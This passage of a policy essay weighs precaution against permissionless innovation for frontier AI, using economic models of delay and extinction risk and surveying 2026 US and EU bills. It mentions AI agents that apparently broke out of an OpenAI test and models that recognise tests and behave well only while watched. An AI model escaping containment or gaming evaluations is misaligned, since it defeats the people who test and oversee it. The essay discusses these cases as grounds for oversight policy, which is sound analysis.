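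4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Extinction clearly meets the third condition, and the wide spread of researchers' estimates suggests that it meets the first. Sacks and Amodei disagree about the fourth. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, notes that scholars on all sides exclude far-fetched fantasies. After the summer of 2026, nobody can dismiss as fantasy the idea that an AI agent might escape from a test, though taking over the internet would require much more.

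The second condition is the hardest to meet, because powerful AI might cure diseases, and people who have those diseases care a great deal about a cure. Sunstein has also objected that Gardiner's rule is nearly trivial when all the conditions hold, since hardly anybody would risk a catastrophe for something they barely wanted. *There is no core to precaution* objects instead that precaution consists of many different practices that no single rule can capture.

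### When waiting pays

Precaution often means delay. To see when delay is worthwhile, suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of paying 10 in each of two periods and a 10 per cent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 150.

- Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = +3.
- Waiting one period, learning the truth and deploying only if the technology is safe is worth 0.9 × 10 = +9.
- Waiting one period and learning nothing is worth 0. Deploying then would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6, so nobody should deploy at all.

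A regulator who asked only whether deployment had a positive expected value would approve it at once and give up the chance of +9. Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. According to an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, it arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn are all present.

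Quasi-option value is not always a sufficient reason to wait. In the example it is 9, the difference between the value of waiting with learning and without it. If the technology yielded 20 per period instead of 10, quasi-option value would rise to 15, but deploying now would be worth 21 and waiting only 18. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking.

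Research during the waiting period doesn't have to be perfect to justify waiting, either. Suppose it never wrongly identifies a safe technology as dangerous, but detects a dangerous one only some of the time. In the original example, waiting is better than deploying now if the research would detect the danger more than 60 per cent of the time. The detection rate could easily be lower than that if an AI model can recognise a test and behave well during it.

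### When only use teaches

If people can learn about a technology's dangers only by deploying it, waiting has no value and deploying now is the better choice. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broad case for this kind of learning in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He argued that people cannot foresee most dangers, and that a society that demands "trial without error" gives up the trials that would have made it safer. He preferred resilience, the ability to notice harm and recover from it, to trying to anticipate every danger. He also thought that new technology makes people safer indirectly by making societies richer, so that they can afford better food, medicine and buildings. He thought anticipation made sense mainly for dangers that people already understood well.

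Fisher and Hanemann agree that deployment is more attractive if it is the only way to learn, but they ask whether it is the only way and how much deployment is necessary. An oil company has to drill to find out whether a field contains oil, but biologists can study the value of a forest without anyone cutting it down. Fisher and Hanemann think the environmental costs of a project can usually be studied without carrying it out.

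If learning whether a technology is safe requires deploying it, a small trial may be enough. Suppose that using the technology at a tenth of full scale for one period gives a tenth of the payoff, risks a tenth of the loss and reveals whether it is safe. The trial, followed by full deployment if the technology is safe, is worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 15 = +8.4, almost as much as learning from research alone. But if even a small trial can set off the whole catastrophe, as a leak of one dangerous pathogen could, the value is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 150 = −5.1, and it would be better to abandon the technology. Wildavsky's method therefore depends on small trials having small consequences.

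Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, works out the same problem for AI. In his model, the more people use the technology, the more likely its harms are to come to light. Suppose it yields 1 per period and does 5 of damage per period if it is harmful. Without learning, a government should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 20 per cent. If the government can learn from full use and withdraw the technology after one period, it should accept a chance of up to 33 per cent. His results compare the best rate of adoption with what it would be if nobody could learn anything:

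| | Only use reveals harm | Research reveals harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption is reversible | Faster | No change |
| Adoption is irreversible | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a government that would adopt the technology on present evidence. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treats extinction as a separate worry. His argument is convincing for effects that depend on how people behave. For example, nobody could have learned in a laboratory what a new social media algorithm would do to a generation of teenagers. He also points out that discovering a harm is of little use if society has no alternative by then, so he wants governments to fund different AI designs even while one dominates the market.

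Research can reveal at least part of the danger of loss of control. OpenAI had not sold its agents to anyone when it discovered that they would break out of a test. However, the test also caused the break-in, so even research carries some of the risks that waiting is meant to avoid.

The cost of regulation can also be hard to reverse, since a company cannot recover the money spent complying with a rule that turns out to be pointless. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether governments should act more strongly now when they expect better information later. They found that the answer depends on people's attitudes to risk, so expecting to learn more is not always a reason for stronger precaution.

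### Slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the argument for waiting to a whole economy. A new technology makes output grow faster in every sector that adopts it, but it may also turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to give it up. A sector should adopt the technology only when

G > μλη × L

Here G is the extra output from using the technology this year, μ is the probability that it has disastrous uses, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would occur if it does, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the lasting loss in that case.

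In their example, μ starts at 20 per cent, λ is 5 per cent and η is 50 per cent, so μλη is 0.5 per cent. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there will not be one, and μ falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Adoption is slow at first and then accelerates. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 per cent, it takes about 40 years to reach every sector, and if it grows by 3.8 per cent, it takes almost 60.

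Acemoglu and Lensman get the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities and continues forever. For a sector with average damage, L starts at about 190 years' worth of the sector's present output at the lower growth rate and 1,050 years' worth at the higher one. Their discount rate of 4 per cent is only just above the higher growth rate, so distant damage counts almost as much as damage today. A short delay also gives up little compared with such an enormous future.

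The result depends heavily on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back after a disaster, η would be zero and each should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one. The result also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology, an assumption Gans rejects. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn more from early use. The 40-year figure is therefore weak guidance for AI, which is already in use across most of the economy.

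A more robust result is that private companies adopt the technology too early, and that the most harmful uses may come first if they are also the most profitable. A tax on each company equal to the damage it ignores would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of every sector to set it. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

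### Weitzman's fat tails

The waiting example and Acemoglu and Lensman's model both multiply each loss by its probability and add up the results. Martin Weitzman, an economist who worked on climate change, showed in 2009 that this sum can grow without limit. Suppose that a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance, one costing $10 trillion has a 0.1 per cent chance, one costing $100 trillion has a 0.01 per cent chance, and so on. Each disaster adds another $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total depends on how many are counted. Statisticians say that such a distribution has a fat tail. If each tenfold increase in damage instead made the disaster a hundred times rarer, the total would settle at about $11 billion.

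Weitzman argued that people with little data should expect fat tails, because they are unsure how widely the possible outcomes range as well as which one will happen. He also made the standard assumption that the harm from each further loss grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Under these assumptions, the expected harm is infinite, and society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk.

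Nobody should follow that advice literally, because the same reasoning would apply to pandemics, asteroids and engineered viruses, and society cannot spend nearly all its income on each. Weitzman knew this and suggested limiting the loss by putting a finite value on human survival. The answer then depends largely on that value and on the shape of the tail, about which there are almost no data. Other economists, including William Nordhaus, objected that his result holds only under rather special conditions. His work is still a useful warning for AI, because an estimate that leaves out the most extreme outcomes as improbable may leave out most of the expected harm.

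### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) avoids infinite losses by giving life a finite value. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. If AI raised consumption by 10 per cent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, it would be worth using. If the risk were 2 per cent, it would be as bad as losing 12 per cent of consumption, and society should stop using AI at once.

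Even at a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, society should eventually stop, because people who are already rich gain less from more money and have more to lose by dying. The stopping time depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, society should stop after 40 years, when people would be 55 times richer and would have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a 4 per cent risk.

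Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in exchange for AI's benefits, compared with a future of 2 per cent growth without it:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because there is a limit to how much better money can make a life. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a person may reasonably risk his life for a good chance of doubling its length. People who already live comfortably may care little about becoming richer, as Gardiner's second condition requires, but few are indifferent to living twice as long.

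All the figures in the table are well above society's threshold of 0.25 per cent calculated earlier, because that example assumed benefits of only $20 trillion, while Jones assumes growth that continues forever. Giving future generations more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves them, since everyone born later would also live longer.

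The high figures come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until the risk is lower. If AI would halve a death rate of 1 per cent a year, a two-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 1 per cent of the population. The delay would prevent as many expected deaths among people now alive as it caused if it lowered the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. Somebody who would accept a 29 per cent risk if the alternative were never having AI should still wait two years if that would reduce the risk to 25 per cent. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and many people would disagree.

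### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A society can also keep developing AI and pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

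In his main example, he assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 per cent, that spending could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best amount is still 8.3 per cent of GDP.

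Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount would fall to zero if spending were only a fifth as effective.

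These results don't depend on placing any value on future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. Although cost-benefit analysis is often seen as opposed to cautious regulation, here it supports more precaution than any government has adopted. The analysis is weakest on effectiveness, because a government can easily spend $300 billion on chips and salaries, but nobody has measured how much that would improve safety.

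### The case for permissionless innovation

The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, through courts, competition, education and changes in habits.

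There is a good argument against requiring developers to prove that a technology is safe before they release it. Regulators can imagine harms more easily than benefits, since they can picture a criminal using a new tool but not the many businesses that people will build with it. In the 1990s the American government let people start online services without a licence, and Thierer credits that policy with much of the country's later lead in the internet industry. An official who had asked each founder to prove that a search engine or an online marketplace was safe would have heard many plausible worries and no reliable forecast of the benefits. Requiring permission also favours large companies that can afford lawyers. Excessive precaution is also harder to notice than excessive permissiveness, because people can see a harmful product and withdraw it, but they don't know what they lost when a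 product was never invented. The measured effects of past precaution show that such losses can be large.

Thierer's default and the Wingspread version put the burden of proof on opposite sides. The choice between them matters little when there is enough evidence to settle most cases. It matters most for a catastrophe without precedent, where neither side can prove much and whoever bears the burden loses. Thierer makes exceptions for some grave and irreversible harms, but somebody still has to show that a danger qualifies. If he required as much proof for extinction as for an ordinary product defect, the proof might come too late to act on.

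His default therefore suits technologies whose worst failures are limited and correctable, which includes most uses of AI. A bank should not need a permit to summarise its emails with a chatbot. The internet of the 1990s was also such a technology, so its success is weak evidence about a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

### What small failures can teach

Smaller failures come before a catastrophe, so developers may be able to learn from those instead. OpenAI's work on containment after the July break-in could prevent a much larger escape that began in the same way. This fits Wildavsky's case for trial and error, since the error was small, somebody noticed it, and the company could correct it.

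He had already debated its limits with the political theorist Robert Goodin, who wrote about nuclear power. Goodin argued that trial and error is appropriate only if the errors will be small and people can recognise them in time to change course. OpenAI's accidents only partly met these conditions, since the company allegedly took days to notice the July escape and its new safeguards failed in September. The lessons may also soon stop applying, because today's models may be too weak to fail in the ways their successors will.

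A more serious difficulty is that some dangers may not cause minor accidents first. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is dangerous, and that half of all dangerous systems would cause minor accidents early on while the other half would cause none until they could do enormous damage. If no minor accident occurs, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 5 per cent. A longer record without accidents does not lower it further, because the remaining dangerous systems would produce the same record.

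Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the loss. Deploying after a clean record is worth +1.5 with the loss of 150 in the waiting example, but −66 with a loss of 1,500. At the larger loss, deployment would be worthwhile only if the early warnings caught at least 94 per cent of dangerous systems. More years of safe operation would not raise the detection rate, since a system of the second kind would operate safely throughout. To raise it, developers or regulators would need tests that expose the danger while the system still appears to behave well.

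## Testing and approval before release

No airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a public authority has certified it, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei proposed regulating frontier models in much the same way. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws at the time that only made companies disclose what they were doing. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and Anthropic (2026) published the details that month in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

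### Which models the rules cover

A regulator cannot test every chatbot, so the law has to single out the models that might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's framework applies to a developer only if it trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill's heaviest duties fall on companies that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

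Computation is easy to measure but an imperfect sign of danger. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers may later want a threshold based on what models can do. The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the official in charge raise the thresholds but not lower them. That helps to spare start-ups, which Sacks worries about, but a dangerous model that takes less computation than the threshold would also escape the rules.

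Some dangers also arise before release. A regime that began at release would not have stopped the July break-in, which started in a test. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend the development and internal use of a model as well as its release. Amodei also looked further inside the companies in November, when he gave five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
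2. Developers must submit to testing and auditing.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people.
5. The law controls the pace of the frontier as a whole.

The fourth principle includes his proposal that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its own research. The wait would apply even if the company never sold the model.

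### Who tests, and what counts as failing

Amodei proposes testing models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Under Anthropic's framework, private evaluators would see the developer's full risk report and its most capable models, and could publish their disagreements with the developer.

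When developers choose and pay the private evaluators that test their models, strict evaluators tend to lose business to lenient ones. Anthropic's framework discusses several remedies, including public ratings of evaluators, random assignment and a common fund to pay them. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of the required standard, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives evaluators a reason not to be too lenient, but they would learn of a mistake only after the model had failed.

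The FRONTIER Act requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even without a $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk, although the safeguard would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion. At a risk of 3 per cent the model would fail, but no evaluator can reliably distinguish 1 per cent from 3 per cent for a disaster that has never happened.

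Anthropic's framework depends less on such estimates. The agency could act if

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards.

Three of these four grounds concern procedure, which an official can check without understanding how a model works. Anthropic also offers lawmakers the option of barring the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. Under that option, an official who read the same evidence as the evaluator and found it more worrying could not act on that conclusion.

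### Who can block a release

Under Anthropic's framework, unlike in aviation, a developer may release a model unless the agency finds a violation. Outside evaluators review a risk report due every six months, so a model might reach the public before any evaluator had reviewed it. The agency can intervene, but developers do not need its approval, so Sacks's comparison with a licensing office fits Amodei's essay better than it fits the framework. OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, is weaker still, because its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

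When the agency finds a violation, Anthropic's framework would allow fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Lawmakers could let the agency impose these measures itself or require it to go to court first.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on preliminary evidence and for 90 days after a full written finding. A new finding could renew the 90-day suspension. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to a federal court. The penalty for defying an order would be up to $10 million a day, about a ninth of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

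Anthropic took the opposite approach in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could block a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

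Suppose a legal dispute over a model takes six weeks. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model stays off the market throughout, and if it turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost six weeks of sales. Under Anthropic's draft, the public is exposed to a model that may be dangerous during those six weeks, unless the judge issues a temporary order. When the possible harm is an irreversible catastrophe, it is better to risk keeping a harmless model off the market, but officials can also abuse the power to block a model before the dispute is settled.

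Anthropic has reason to worry about such abuse. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of its models. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that the government cited a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) in one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". On 26 June the models were still offline and the two sides were discussing a common method for judging jailbreaks, which suggests that the government had acted without an agreed standard.

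This episode weakens the argument that rejecting an approval regime keeps the government out of release decisions. The government had already intervened, and a law with fixed grounds, time limits and appeals would have given Anthropic more protection. Hashim thinks the October draft went too far with such protections because Anthropic was trying to shield itself from a capricious administration.

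### After release

Tests miss some problems, so a regime also needs a way to learn from those that appear in use. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer would report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, certain kinds of deception by a model, and loss of control that kills or injures somebody. The July break-in injured nobody, so it might not have counted unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way the definition covers. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control. Even so, after the break-in, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containment (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

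A fifteen-day reporting deadline is long for an accident that is still spreading. A botnet like the one Amodei fears could do most of its damage before the report was due.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the developer cannot withdraw the model. Checks on open models therefore have to catch every problem before release. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this by treating publication of the weights as a substantial change, which would require a new report on the model's risks.

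### The law in December 2026

None of the main frontier AI laws in the United States or Europe requires a public body's approval before release. They do impose duties before any harm occurs, so they are partly precautionary.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million. Each developer writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes a reason, so a developer that dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, could still comply. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it called the bill's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations an acceptable starting point but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

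New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal before signing.

Illinois's SB 315 adds independent third-party audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* describes as the main difference from the California and New York laws. An audit can show whether a company follows its own rules, but it does not ensure that those rules are strict.

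The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must evaluate the model, try to make it fail, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, and it can restrict or recall a model. This makes the AI Act the most precautionary of the four, but a developer may still release a model without the Commission's prior approval.

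CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest American state bills failed while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The laws that passed mostly make companies' voluntary promises enforceable, which helps when a company breaks its promises but not when it promises little.

President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, but the reviews are voluntary.

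### The federal drafts

The bills in Congress differ most over who can stop a model and whether federal law would displace states' own rules, known as preemption.

| Draft | Trigger | Power to stop a model | State law | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan, June | Developer with revenue above $500 million | Relies on audits and fines of up to $1 million a day | Displaces laws on AI development for three years | Forerunner of the FRONTIER Act |
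| FRONTIER Act, July | Model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; imminent catastrophic risk for a suspension | Commerce Secretary, for up to 90 days at a time | Displaces rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | With two House committees |
| Senate duty of care, September | The most capable models | Government, subject to challenge in court | Displaces state AI laws | Under negotiation, without a published text |
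| Anthropic, October | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Displaces rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Under revision |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Some conservatives also disliked preemption. Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

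The Senate draft comes from the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Meanwhile, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

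Anthropic's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is almost the same as those in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. The dollar figure is low for a catastrophe, since Anthropic has agreed to pay more than that to settle a copyright case. The requirement that the risk be imminent is much harder to meet. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Officials might be able to show that a criminal was about to use a model to build a weapon, but they could hardly show that a model that had behaved well in every test was about to become dangerous.

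Anthropic's position on state law has changed several times. Its June framework opposed preemption unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. The October draft would have displaced state laws on frontier safety, and according to Hashim it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. After the leak, Anthropic said its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz).

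No draft seems close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committees on 23 July. By mid-September House committees had approved 11 other AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 30 November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal legislation had largely stalled. Bills not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders want a law, but President Trump could veto it.

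### Can testers know enough?

A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much harder to prove that the model can't, because testers may have missed a way to get the model to do it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) called it extremely likely that evaluations at the time would overlook important threats or underestimate what models could do. Testers can partly compensate by using what criminals lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the model and retrains it.

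In July 2026, AI safety testing still depended on companies working voluntarily with outside evaluators, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act would both require developers to give evaluators access to their models or records.

Testing whether a model would deliberately cause harm is harder still, because a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test, leaving evaluators to work out how it would behave in ordinary use. Axios quotes a warning that such test-gaming could eventually lead to "full-blown AI doom scenarios" if nobody fixes it.

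Suppose that a dangerous model misbehaves in 1 per cent of tempting situations when it does not suspect a test. Testers need about 300 such situations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If it suspects a test 90 per cent of the time, and always behaves well when it does, they need about 3,000. Computers can run 3,000 tests, so suspicion alone need not prevent testers from catching the model. But if the model recognises every test in which serious harm seems possible, no number of tests will be enough. However, a model that considers whether it is in a test may still behave exactly as it would have anyway.

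Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road. Monitoring could similarly expose an AI model that behaves well only during tests, provided its first misbehaviour after release was small.

Tests are better at finding reasons to stop a release than at showing that a very capable model is safe. A regulator that demanded proof of safety might have to block every leading model, but if it approved any model that passed its tests, it could approve one that behaved deceptively during them. The most useful safeguards may be those that do not depend on the model's honesty, such as protection against theft, strong containment, and limits on what a company lets a new model do.

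### Queues

A strict approval regime could easily create a growing queue. If an agency can assess ten models a year and developers submit twelve, the queue grows by two each year. After five years it holds ten models, and a new one waits a year for its turn. Amodei worries about this problem in medicine, where drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through approval and where he expects AI to produce far more candidates than the agencies can handle.

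He thinks AI is different because its risks are new and appear quickly. A better reason to expect shorter queues is that only a handful of companies would meet the thresholds, and evaluators already inside them could start testing before training ended. The agency would still need enough skilled staff, and Axios reports that AI testers already cannot keep up. A legal deadline after which developers could release their models would end the queue, but only by letting untested models through.

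The objection is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposals, because they do not require developers to wait for permission.

### Capture

Rules can protect large companies from small ones even if nobody intends it. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1 per cent for one earning $20 billion. Revenue thresholds protect the smallest companies, but a company growing towards the threshold may have a reason to stay below it or to sell itself to a larger rival.

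Sacks suspects that Anthropic wants rules that burden its rivals. The leaked draft is poor evidence for his theory, since a company with that aim would hardly write a bill with weak audits and make it so difficult to block a model. The draft better fits a different kind of capture, in which the industry gets rules that barely constrain it. Under the draft, evaluators would certify themselves and could take payment from the developer as long as it did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

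A government can also favour its friends or punish its critics. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standard and would give developers a fast appeal to the courts. These protections make arbitrary decisions harder, but they also help developers delay justified ones.

### China

Sacks argues that testing would cause the United States to lose its lead. How much of its lead the country would lose depends on what the rules delay. If developers carry on with research while each American model waits 30 days for tests before release, every model reaches customers a month late, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. A ban on using new models in research would slow the research itself, so the delays could add up. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against Amodei's speed limit than against tests before release.

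Amodei answers, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He supports three bills to that end, including one on chip security. Strong security rules could also protect the lead, since stealing a model would immediately give China the benefit of American research. China also requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many public chatbots, though mainly to control political content. This shows that testing before release need not cripple an AI industry, but not that China would slow its companies down over the risk of losing control of AI.

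An American law would do little about dangerous models from abroad. The FRONTIER Act covers foreign developers that do business in the United States, but it could not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese open model. Domestic testing would still reduce the danger from American models, which are the most capable.

### Rules that age quickly

Congress is slow, and a threshold or test it writes into law may be out of date within a year. One solution is to let an agency update the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and could revoke an evaluator's licence when technology had made its methods obsolete. Anthropic's October draft would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. This contradicted Anthropic's position a year earlier, when it wrote about California's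 bill that regulators should be able to update their rules.

Flexible rules give officials more discretion, and discretion made the June restriction on Anthropic's models so hard to predict. A law could limit the agency to certain risks and remedies while leaving the tests open to revision. Officials could still abuse their discretion, but this would be safer than writing today's tests into law, because developers could train their models to pass those tests.

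Even flexible rules take time to start. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write the main regulations and developers at least a year to publish their frameworks. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the first frameworks would be due in March 2028. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027, before that deadline.

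## What past precaution saved and what it cost

A regulator can err by allowing something dangerous or by blocking something safe. Stricter rules usually reduce the first error and increase the second. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products awaiting approval are dangerous. A lenient test blocks 90 of the dangerous products and 90 of the 900 safe ones. A stricter test blocks 99 dangerous products and 270 safe ones. Because the stricter test blocks nine more dangerous products but also 180 more safe ones, it is better only if a dangerous product does more than 20 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

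As Thierer's defence of permissionless innovation implies, the victims of holding back a useful technology are harder to see than the victims of allowing a dangerous one. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the United States approved no new drugs for high blood pressure between 1963 and 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain. One of those drugs might have saved an American who died of a stroke in 1970, but his family would have had no reason to blame a regulator.

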